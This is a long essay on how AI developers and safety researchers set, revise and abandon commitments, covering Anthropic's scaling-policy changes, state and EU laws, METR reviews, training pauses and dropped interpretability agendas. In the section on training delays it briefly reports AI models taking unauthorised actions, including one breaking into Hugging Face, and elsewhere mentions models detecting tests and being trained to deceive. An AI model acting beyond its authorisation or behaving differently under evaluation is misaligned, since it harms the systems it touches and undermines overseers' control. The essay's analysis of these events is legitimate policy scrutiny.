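California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to large companies that train the most powerful models. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it at least once a year. The framework must explain what would lead the company to update it. If a company makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. Amendments brought it close to the Californian law, and it also requires an annual review and published reasons for material changes.

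Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess their frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think a framework has become inadequate or that they are not following it. They must give every update a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why. They must also send the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. This goes further than the American laws, because an official can compare the company's stated reasons with details that the public never sees.

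None of these laws sets the thresholds or forbids a company from lowering them. Under SB 53, a company can face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but not for replacing it with a weaker one and publishing a justification. A company that expects to miss a standard therefore has a reason to make the standard vaguer first. The laws at least require the company to do this openly and publish reasons that critics can test later.

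Anthropic says it will use a separate document to address legal requirements, such as those in SB 53, that go beyond or differ from its Responsible Scaling Policy. If the separate document is the one that satisfies the law, Anthropic might be able to change its better-known policy without being legally required to justify the change.

### What an outsider can check

Deadlines are the easiest commitments to check. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) dates the second risk report to 14 August, less than six months after the policy that introduced these reports took effect. The next is due by 14 February 2027. Anyone can also compare successive versions of the policy to see whether the changelog mentions every difference. About once a year, a third party must check whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, though not whether the results were safe.

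Anthropic makes the more important judgments itself. It decides whether it has crossed a threshold, whether its evidence about competitors is strong enough, and whether an argument that risk is contained is convincing. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

Outside reviewers can publicly disagree with AI developers, as METR has with Anthropic, though neither of the METR findings described here obliged Anthropic to act. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. After the August report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic had already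 crossed its threshold.

Readers can't easily decide who is right either. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers go faster, which is a real danger if the evidence shows how to speed up AI research. But this also means that developers are likely to withhold the most evidence when the threshold matters most.

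The policy tries to deal with this by requiring outside review in some cases. A Risk Report must go to at least one independent reviewer if it covers a highly capable model and its redactions would prevent a reader from judging its conclusions. Any one of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can decide that the redactions are that serious, which is a fairly good safeguard. But only Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable. The Trust can ask for a review in other cases, but thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so for the August report.

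Anthropic's duty to get an outside review is uncertain even after it decides that it has crossed the threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company declared this threshold met, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. Both statements can be true, since the first concerns the company's pace and the second a single model. But the duty applies to reports on highly capable models, and Anthropic could argue that it doesn't have such a model yet. It could remove the doubt by requiring an outside review of every redacted report from the day it declares the threshold met.

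## What happened when Anthropic's models neared its thresholds?

When Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, its policy did not require it to stop. A year earlier, the same declaration would probably have required the company to halt or slow its work until it could protect its models from government-backed hackers. Anthropic removed that requirement in February 2026, before it was triggered, and people still disagree about whether the company was correcting a badly designed rule or breaking a promise.

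### The promise

In September 2023 Anthropic sorted AI models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level called for safeguards against misuse and against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic's models were then at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that could, for example, help people make biological weapons. Anthropic described these two levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it couldn't yet tell which safeguards would suit models several generations away.

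The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reprints an early argument about how firm the policy was. A critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, replied that the critic couldn't have read it. He quoted its promise to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures", and added that Anthropic had promised to set the conditions for stopping beyond ASL-3 by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic dropped this second promise in a later version, and in February 2026 it still called its higher levels largely undefined.

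Anthropic expected some of the later safeguards to be too difficult for any company to implement alone. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic planned to add safeguards and show its evidence to governments and other developers, in the hope that they would act too. Its promise to pause therefore depended partly on a forecast of how they would respond.

### The first test

The first test came in the spring of 2025, when Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4 and could no longer make a good case that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low. On 14 May it published version 2.2 of its policy, which narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that safeguards no longer had to stop theft by employees who already had access to the systems that process a model's weights. On 22 May Anthropic released Opus 4 and announced that the ASL-3 safeguards were in force.

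Anthropic therefore had its safeguards ready on time, but it had made the standard easier to meet eight days earlier. The revision does well on two of the three checks for goalpost-moving, because both versions are public for readers to compare and Anthropic could still have failed the narrower standard, which covered criminal hackers and other employees. It does badly on the third check, timing, because Anthropic was about to switch on its safeguards and must have had a good idea of which version it could meet.

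Holden Karnofsky's account partly excuses Anthropic. Karnofsky helped METR design this kind of policy in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the later rewrite. He was defending his own work, and he is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president, but he is unusually frank about what went wrong. He recalls that staff disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard meant. Some thought it had to stop even skilled engineers with authorised access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time they had. Others had always read it less strictly and saw the revision as a clarification. Outsiders still have good reason to be suspicious, because Anthropic settled this disagreement in favour of the easier reading just before it had to meet the standard.

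### What the promise achieved

Anthropic and Karnofsky both say the policy led to stronger defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The main defence is a set of classifiers, separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous material. Karnofsky thinks researchers prioritised these largely because the policy required them.

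Besides the work of building the classifiers, engineers had to fit them into every product and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure companies selling Anthropic's models on their own platforms used the same protections. These people had different managers and priorities. Karnofsky believes that without a public requirement, only some teams would have treated the work as important, and that the defences would have been weak as a result.

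This is good evidence that a public commitment can act as a forcing function, though it comes from people who wanted the policy to look useful. Anthropic also reports that some other companies have since built similar classifiers for biological weapons, and counts this as a success because it had hoped rivals would copy its policy. But developers might have built such classifiers anyway once their models became dangerous enough.

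Karnofsky is less sure that the work was the best use of people's time. The classifiers cover a narrow set of topics, and moderate protection across more topics might have been better. He has similar doubts about security, where the policy pushed Anthropic to limit how much data could leave its systems so that a thief could not quickly copy a model's weights. He thinks this was a reasonable bet but worries that it drew attention away from many duller improvements that would have protected against a wider range of attacks.

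### Why Anthropic gave it up

Anthropic said it made the February rewrite partly because its thresholds were much harder to judge than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing did not show that the risk was high, because knowing biology is different from being able to make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

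When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. This was a manageable burden at ASL-3, but at the next level the same caution might have meant stopping work for years. Uncertainty also undermined the plan to use thresholds as alarms, because a company that didn't know whether its own model was dangerous would struggle to persuade a government to act.

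Anthropic's second reason was that governments had moved slowly, with Washington more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Its third was that it could not achieve some of the later safeguards alone. It cited RAND's highest security level, which RAND says is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of its models reaching the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to have the matching protections ready by then without pausing, or restricting the models so heavily that it would amount to a pause.

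Anthropic also argued, as its current policy still does, that careless developers would set the pace if it paused alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version that took effect on 24 February, admitted that this situation had not yet arisen. It also said that Anthropic could have avoided the problem by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Anthropic deserves some credit for this, because a lenient definition would have been much harder for outsiders to spot than a withdrawn promise.

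Some of these reasons fit the definition of policy learning better than others. Anthropic had learned from experience that its thresholds were ambiguous and that public requirements could get work done. The political argument is more like a forecast, and the outlook changed quickly. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people at Anthropic and three other AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter within hours (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). If a hostile political climate was a good reason to drop the promise, a better climate should be a reason to reconsider it, but Anthropic has not restored it.

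### Pressure on the people who judged the models

Karnofsky says the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgment of its own models. If staff had decided that a model crossed one of the next thresholds, the policy would have required a pause or slowdown that could have badly damaged the company, with little benefit to the public in his view. He felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions, but it would be hard for him to know, since people under such pressure usually find their own conclusions reasonable.

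His testimony is some of the best evidence for the sceptics' claim about abandonment conditions. A strict consequence gave people a reason to avoid the finding that would trigger it, even though many of them cared deeply about safety. The executives Boulding, Morgan and Staelin studied had a similar problem with failing products, and did better when somebody else set the rule or made the decision.

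Anthropic could have kept the consequence and given the decision to an outsider. Karnofsky's reservations about outside review may explain why it did not. He thinks a reviewer with access to confidential information could do great damage by judging unfairly, because the company could not respond publicly without revealing secrets. Suitable reviewers are also scarce, since many people in AI safety have friends at Anthropic or might hope for donations from its staff. These difficulties are real, but they are also reasons to doubt Anthropic's judgments about itself.

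Instead, Anthropic changed its policy so that finding it had met a threshold would no longer force it to stop. Karnofsky predicted that this would make staff more honest about risk. Anthropic's declaration in November 2026 that it had met its most serious threshold is consistent with his prediction, since the old policy would have given it the most reason to avoid that finding. But the prediction is hard to test, because AI had also advanced a great deal by then and METR had already found it plausible that Anthropic had met the threshold.

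Karnofsky thinks a goal works best as a forcing function if it is ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial, meaning that it would still be worth pursuing if circumstances changed or other uses of the effort came along. Strong protection against jailbreaks was ambitious and turned out to be achievable. The ASL-4 goals were so far out of reach that staff seemed able only to try long shots that would probably waste their time, or to improve security gradually and hope that the requirements didn't apply soon. He compares this to running five kilometres, where most people will go faster if they aim for a personal best than for the world record.

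This advice helps people get work done, but it doesn't tell a company when to stop. A runner who misses a personal best can try again, but an abandonment condition matters most when the goal turns out to be unachievable, because the backers then have to change course. If Anthropic sets only goals that it expects to achieve, it may improve its safeguards steadily and still fall short of what its models require. The 2023 policy used the same safeguards as targets for staff and as conditions for continuing. Karnofsky separated the two in version 3.0, which kept the targets but turned most of the conditions into recommendations for the whole industry.

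### Was it ever binding?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". They were alluding to Ulysses, Elster's example of self-binding. Habryka says some of them also told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. He says Karnofsky, however, had always described the policy to him as less binding.

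Habryka calls Anthropic's old policy unworkable and says the company was right to drop it, but argues that people who break promises should still answer for it. Mowshowitz takes a similar view. He thanks Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. But he argues that people had relied on Anthropic's promise, including when deciding how far to support the company, and that breaking it makes future agreements between companies and governments harder. He now wants Anthropic to say it "intends" to do things and to stop using the word "committed".

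Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, raised the central objection by asking Anthropic's staff when the company had decided that its commitment depended on a favourable environment. The point of a commitment, he wrote, is that people can rely on it when the environment is unfavourable. He said the staff had been using the promise to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict laws.

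Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, gave an unusually candid answer. He knew of discussions about a policy like version 3.0 from January 2025, but said there was no single moment of decision. He agreed that much of the 2023 text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had made the commitments sound firmer than they turned out to be, and he counted himself among those who had shown poor judgment. But he argued that trying out safety rules as voluntary policies had been useful, because a company can drop precise thresholds that work badly more easily than a government can repeal a law.

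Anthropic's defenders can also point to an escape clause in section 7.1.7 of the second version. Under it, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so created a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to act. METR had suggested a similar clause in 2023. Karnofsky says he never expected these policies to cause a large voluntary pause, and that his aims were to push companies to improve their safeguards, to try out rules that governments could adopt, and to build agreement about the risks.

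The clause weakens the claim that Anthropic had promised to stop whatever happened, but it does not cover what the company did in February. It applied when a careless rival was at or near a threshold, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. Mowshowitz points out that under the new policy Anthropic may cross a threshold first. Karnofsky considered waiting to introduce the new policy until the clause applied. He decided against it, partly because staff would have had to work towards two incompatible sets of goals, and partly because he feared that using the clause would alarm nobody and teach other companies that they could drop inconvenient commitments.

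Hubinger still defends his 2023 comment, which he says was about where the policy drew its lines, not whether Anthropic might later move them. He says he always expected such policies to succeed mainly by becoming law, and that people should put less weight on these policies now that he thinks this is very unlikely. Habryka replies that the old policy never made clear when Anthropic would actually pause, because that depended on whether its leaders still thought pausing was a good idea at the time.

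Habryka's reply applies to almost any promise that a company can amend by itself, but such promises aren't worthless, because breaking them angers people and that can hurt the company. Karnofsky thinks this anger makes companies afraid to fix mistakes, and would prefer people to judge each change on its merits. Mowshowitz answers that the anger was the enforcement mechanism. Both have a point. Companies have little reason to keep a difficult promise if they expect no anger for breaking it, but they will avoid good changes as well as bad ones if they expect the same anger for every change.

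The February revision was better timed than the one in May 2025. Anthropic had not yet declared that it had crossed the thresholds that would have required a pause, and people inside the company had discussed the change for a year. But its leaders already thought they might cross those thresholds soon and knew they would not be ready, so they made the revision with a fairly reliable forecast of the result.

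Readers can easily compare the old policy with the new one, because Anthropic announced the change openly and explained it at length. But the new policy would not oblige Anthropic to stop if it missed its new goals or published a poor Risk Report, and its remaining promises to delay depend on what its competitors are doing. The threshold for automated research is still within reach, since Anthropic declared it met four months after making it stricter in July.

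### Delays that no threshold required

Karnofsky wrote in February that he did not expect any leading AI company to slow its work significantly because of a policy like this. Anthropic has since slowed its work twice, both times for other reasons.

The first slowdown followed incidents in which Anthropic's models acted without authorisation, including one involving Claude Mythos 5 during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Nolan reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, but Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) says the company paused only the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks after its own models broke into Hugging Face. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan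 that these were good first steps but that the industry needed predictable slowdowns that others could verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

The second began without an incident. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for the industry to improve AI more slowly. On 30 November, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training a language model. He explained that the company had decided to require better alignment and security than it then had. He still called a general pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

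Anthropic held back a model because its safeguards were not good enough, much as it had promised to do in 2023. But it chose the standard for those safeguards when it already knew they fell short. That is usually a warning sign, but here the change made the standard stricter and slowed the company down, so it is hard to see it as an attempt to avoid an unwelcome verdict. The episode also shows that Anthropic can delay training without a binding rule, though not that it would do so if the delay threatened its position, which is the situation the old promise was meant for.

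Outsiders also can't easily tell how much the delay changed. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post that quotes the announcement, one reader asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and was about to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the delay were a cover for racing ahead, someone inside the company would probably expose it. A promise made in advance would have answered some of these doubts, because readers would have known what Anthropic was supposed to stop and when.

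Amodei describes the six-week delay as very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The delay stops one training run while Anthropic's other research continues. Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because a delay can shrink a company's lead without giving the world much more time.

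Anthropic also announced a rule, so far adopted only as an experiment, that for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. The statistician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, says this offer is so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. But Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to the rule while AI took over more and more of the research, the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. That is several times the effect of the six-week delay, because the rule would apply again to each new model.

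In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving proposes a stronger kind of pause that would still not commit a company to stopping indefinitely. A single company would stop its frontier training, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume if its example didn't lead others to pause. This would partly answer Karnofsky's worry about stopping while careless rivals continue, because the pause would have its own abandonment condition. Irving admits that companies find it hard to promise to act on ambiguous evidence. Judging whether a rival has really paused could be as hard as judging whether a model has crossed a threshold.

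The November delay also tested a promise by Mowshowitz, a critic of Anthropic. In April, he predicted that Anthropic would use its competitors as an excuse to go ahead almost regardless of risk whenever stopping was expensive. He promised to say publicly that he had been wrong if the company ever paused "for an extended period, in a way that is importantly costly". The promise sets a condition for abandoning a belief, and both the belief and the promised action are clear. But it doesn't specify how long or how costly the pause must be, and Mowshowitz himself decides whether the condition has been met.

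Mowshowitz (2026) responded to Amodei on 2 December in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He acknowledged that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not, but he still called its best practices "woefully inadequate". Whether the six-week delay meets his condition depends on how he measures it. Six weeks is long in a race between rival companies but short compared with the years of slowdown that Lifland's group thinks safety requires. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

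## How have AI safety research agendas been dropped so far?

A research team gives up much less by dropping an agenda than an AI company does by pausing its next model, and several AI safety teams have publicly dropped agendas since 2020. None of them seems to have first published a complete condition for doing so. Some stopped because their leaders had lost hope or resigned, while others had measurements to support the decision.

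### Two agendas that ended without a test

In 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, began a new set of research directions, hoping to find foundations for advanced AI that people could understand from the start, as an alternative to opaque neural networks. In 2018 MIRI said it would keep most of this work private by default. In December 2020 it announced in *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the effort had largely failed, and that neither its director, Nate Soares, nor its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope in it to keep it as the main focus.

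Few organisations admit failure so plainly. But MIRI based its decision on two people's confidence in the work, and it had published so little of that work that outsiders couldn't judge whether it had stopped too early or too late. It had no replacement ready and described itself as regrouping. In January 2024 it said it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research.

In July 2023 OpenAI set its Superalignment team the goal of solving, within four years, the core technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run many copies of it. OpenAI promised the work 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. It also hinted at who would judge the result, saying that a solution would have to convince other machine learning and safety researchers.

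The team lasted ten months. In May 2024 its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with the company's leadership about its priorities and that his team had struggled to get computing power. The team did not end because of a finding about alignment, and its agenda continued when Leike went on to similar work at Anthropic. A condition about resources would have been more useful to the team than the four-year target. For example, its leaders could have publicly committed to declaring the plan unworkable if they had not received a stated amount of computing power by the end of 2023.

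### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers had more evidence to go on when they began to doubt sparse autoencoders, which by 2024 were the most popular tool for understanding what happens inside a language model. Neurons are the natural parts of a model to study, but a single neuron often seems to respond to several unrelated things. The most famous example, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a model with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts.

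A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to untangle this. It converts a model's activations, the list of numbers x, into a much longer list of numbers called latents, nearly all of them zero. It then uses the few that are not zero to rebuild the original list as x̂. In one common version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero latents)

The first part is the error in the rebuilt list, and λ sets the penalty for each latent in use. Researchers hoped that each latent would stand for a single concept, such as violence or a question mark. They don't have to specify the concepts in advance, so the autoencoder might reveal some that nobody had thought of. But there is no list of a model's true concepts, so researchers can't directly check whether an autoencoder has found them.

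### An outsider's forecasts

On 5 May 2024 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next autoencoder paper would achieve, with a probability for each. The paper appeared on 21 May, and Casper scored it the same day in *EIS XIII* (Casper, 2024). For each achievement to which he had given probability p, the paper gained 1 − p points if it succeeded and lost p points if it failed. With a probability of 20 per cent, for example, it would gain 0.8 points for success and lose 0.2 for failure.

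If Casper's probabilities were right, the average score would be zero. In this example, a 20 per cent chance of gaining 0.8 balances an 80 per cent chance of losing 0.2. The total equals the number of achievements minus the sum of the probabilities, so a negative total means that the paper achieved less than he expected. The paper did three of the ten things and scored −0.74, which means he had expected 3.74 achievements on average.

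Everything he had given more than a 50 per cent chance happened, and nothing he had given less did. The paper could still disappoint him because there can be a fair chance of at least one of seven achievements even when each is unlikely, and the paper contained none of them.

A shortfall of 0.74 is also small. Casper's total would fit, for example, a 90 per cent chance for each of the three things that happened and about 15 per cent for each of the other seven. If the ten were independent, luck alone would then typically move the score by about 1.1 points. The score is therefore weak evidence that the research was going badly, and the specific predictions that failed are more informative. Casper accepted that Anthropic had found features relevant to safety, which he counted as a proof of concept. But Anthropic had not shown that autoencoders could find and remove a harmful behaviour as well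 as existing methods could.

Casper thought that autoencoders might still prove useful, but he had begun to wonder whether a wish to look safe explained Anthropic's approach better than practical safety work did. One reader replied that learning whether the method works on larger models was important in itself. Another said they would be more inclined to agree with Casper if Anthropic made no significant progress within a year on testing how robust its approach was.

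Anyone can set a condition for someone else's agenda in this way, and an outsider has less reason to choose an easy one. Casper published his predictions, with dates and probabilities, before the result. But he also judged the result himself and had named no score at which anybody should stop, and Anthropic had not agreed to any of this.

### DeepMind's test

In March 2025, ten months later, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported the kind of comparison that Casper had found missing. They wrote that they, like much of the field, had put a great deal of work into autoencoders without knowing how well autoencoders worked. They reasoned that if the method was ever going to help with something as hard as understanding deception, it should already make some easier task possible. They chose the task of recognising users who want to do harm, because it mattered to people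 outside their field and they expected autoencoders to have an advantage on it.

For training, the team combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another. It disguised some of the harmful requests with jailbreaks, such as asking the model to play a character. It also paired some harmful-looking text with innocent tasks, such as counting the words. The final test used out-of-distribution data, meaning data that differs in kind from the training data. It drew on different datasets, jailbreaks and innocent tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals. The team used 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for the out-of-distribution test.

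The team then compared two kinds of probe on Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of all the model's activations at one layer, while an autoencoder probe uses only a few of the autoencoder's latents. The team expected the linear probe to do well on familiar examples but thought the autoencoder probe might do better on new ones, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

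The opposite happened. The team scored each probe by how often it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The linear probe scored 1 on training and validation data and 0.999 on the new data. A probe using a single latent could not fit the training data. A probe using about 20 latents was nearly perfect on familiar kinds of examples but distinctly worse on new ones.

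Before reporting this result, the team tested a possible explanation for it. They had trained their autoencoders on ordinary text rather than the model's own conversations, so the autoencoders might have missed concepts that matter in chat. New autoencoders trained on chat data did better, as predicted, but closed only about half the gap. The second attempt was justified by Lakatos's idea of progress, because the team's explanation predicted an improvement that they could check.

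Another experiment suggested one reason. The team trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations. It scored about 0.002 lower than a probe trained on the original activations on familiar data, but 0.048 lower on the new data, or 0.039 lower with the chat version. The autoencoder was therefore discarding some of the information a probe needs to recognise harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts.

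The comparison was slightly unfair to autoencoders because they helped the researchers clean the data, which presumably helped the linear probe too. The researchers noticed that one of the latents that best separated the two datasets responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team removed clues like this. However, Kantamneni and colleagues had shown in a parallel study that simpler methods could also find them.

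The task was also too easy for the linear probe, which scored 0.999. An autoencoder could at best have matched that, so the test could provide evidence against autoencoders but little in their favour. The team had partly allowed for this, since it would have treated a close result as encouraging if the autoencoder worked in a usefully different way.

### Why the team stopped

The team called its results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". It was no longer sure that even a perfect autoencoder should have performed best, because harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The autoencoder might also have failed to learn the right concepts, or it might have represented misleading patterns as clearly as useful ones. This is Duhem's problem again, because the experiment could not show which assumption was wrong.

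Other groups' results settled the DeepMind team's decision. Kantamneni and colleagues had tested autoencoder probes on many datasets and found that they rarely did best, and then mainly when the labels were badly corrupted or perhaps when data were scarce. Farrell and colleagues reported negative results for using autoencoders to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and Wu and colleagues for using them to steer what a model says. Apollo Research found that linear probes also beat autoencoder probes at detecting deception. Some results were positive, including a small advantage that Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found in detecting misuse of biology. But the DeepMind team thought that most of the clear successes came from somewhat niche or contrived settings, and that good uses should be easier to find if autoencoders were a big step forward.

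Weak results can add up. Suppose someone gives autoencoders a 50 per cent chance of transforming the field, and each negative result is 1.5 times more likely if they won't than if they will. One such result lowers the chance to 40 per cent, and four independent ones lower it to about 16 per cent. But the actual results were not fully independent, because several of the studies used autoencoders that DeepMind itself had released for its Gemma models. A flaw in that set could have affected all of those studies.

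The team gave autoencoder research a lower priority and turned to other work, including studying models deliberately trained to deceive. It said it could imagine returning if it found a particularly important and manageable question, or if there was significant progress on the method's core problems. One of these problems is feature absorption, in which a latent for a general concept fails to activate in some cases because a more specific latent covers them. For others, the team referred readers to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review that two of its members had helped write.

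Teams rarely name conditions for returning to an agenda. Doing so is useful because people who have moved on have little reason to keep checking whether they were right. But this team's conditions had no threshold or date, and neither did its original test. The team says it chose the task, the baseline and a rough idea of success beforehand, but it reports no score at which it had agreed to stop.

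The researchers were testing their own agenda and still accepted an unwelcome result, which the executives in Boulding, Morgan and Staelin's experiment mostly failed to do. The result was easier to accept because, like scientists at a large drug company, they could move to other projects without losing their jobs. It also gave them a method they could use, since linear probes had turned out to be very accurate and needed little compute.

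### What happened to autoencoders afterwards

DeepMind's team moved further away from its old agenda in December 2025. Its leader, Neel Nanda, and his colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had given up ambitious reverse-engineering, the attempt to work out a model's complete mechanisms. They would instead work directly on safety problems and measure their progress on proxy tasks, and they urged other researchers to join them. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said one influence on the change was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell it was being tested.

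Not everyone took this advice. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, which lists Nanda's post among the critiques of the field, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time people work on reverse-engineering. If everyone had taken the advice, the field would have had the problem in Zollman's models, where nobody is left to discover that an abandoned idea works.

Some researchers still find autoencoders useful. The June edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them "a valuable tool" and introduces a version that averages over a whole turn of a conversation. This is consistent with DeepMind's decision. Smith and colleagues had lost confidence that autoencoders would transform the field, but they still expected them to be useful for some purposes, such as exploring strange behaviour.

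In October 2026, Nick Cammarata raised a more basic challenge in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped find the original evidence for superposition, and now argues that he and others misread it. In 2019, he and Chris Olah had found a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now says that nothing later in the network recovers the car information from those neurons, so the network was not storing it there.

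Cammarata also retrained the image model in which he had found this circuit, with modern improvements to its design. He had once found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer, but now 99 to 100 per cent were easy to interpret. In a preliminary check of the language model Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues at the company Goodfire estimated that roughly 90 per cent of the neuron functions they examined had one main job and that 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. An OpenAI project that he started in 2023 had found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

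If Cammarata is right, autoencoders were built to solve a problem that mostly didn't exist, and researchers can study neurons directly. He presents this as a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on what counts as one job. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the work but notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to their models, whose designs are secret.

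DeepMind's decision would then resemble Stas's decision to stop purifying chlorine. The team would have been right to give up autoencoders but too pessimistic about the larger aim of reverse-engineering. A condition for dropping autoencoders should therefore not also have required dropping reverse-engineering, since another tool might succeed.

### A grant that general progress overtook

ARIA, a British government agency that funds risky research, cancelled part of its Safeguarded AI programme because it expected others to do the work. The £59 million programme aimed to provide mathematical guarantees of safety for powerful AI. Its first thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), describes a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system control something like an electricity grid only after a proof that the chance of a dangerous outcome was below an agreed limit.

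The work had three strands. The first was to build a language for describing real systems and a program to check proofs about them. The second was to use machine learning to write the descriptions, search for proofs and train controllers that could pass the check. The third was to try the results in industry. The thesis set a clear aim for the machine learning strand, to produce a controller for an important system, at least in simulation, with proven safety limits and better performance than controllers without such limits. But its main text gives no dated milestones for that strand and no condition for ending it.

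In June 2025 ARIA invited bids for the machine learning work. According to ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a single non-profit would receive £18 million, nearly a third of the programme's money, to work from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. Applicants had to propose milestones, choose a measure for each objective and show how well existing tools scored. They also had to predict how the scores would change over two years, allowing for general improvements in AI.

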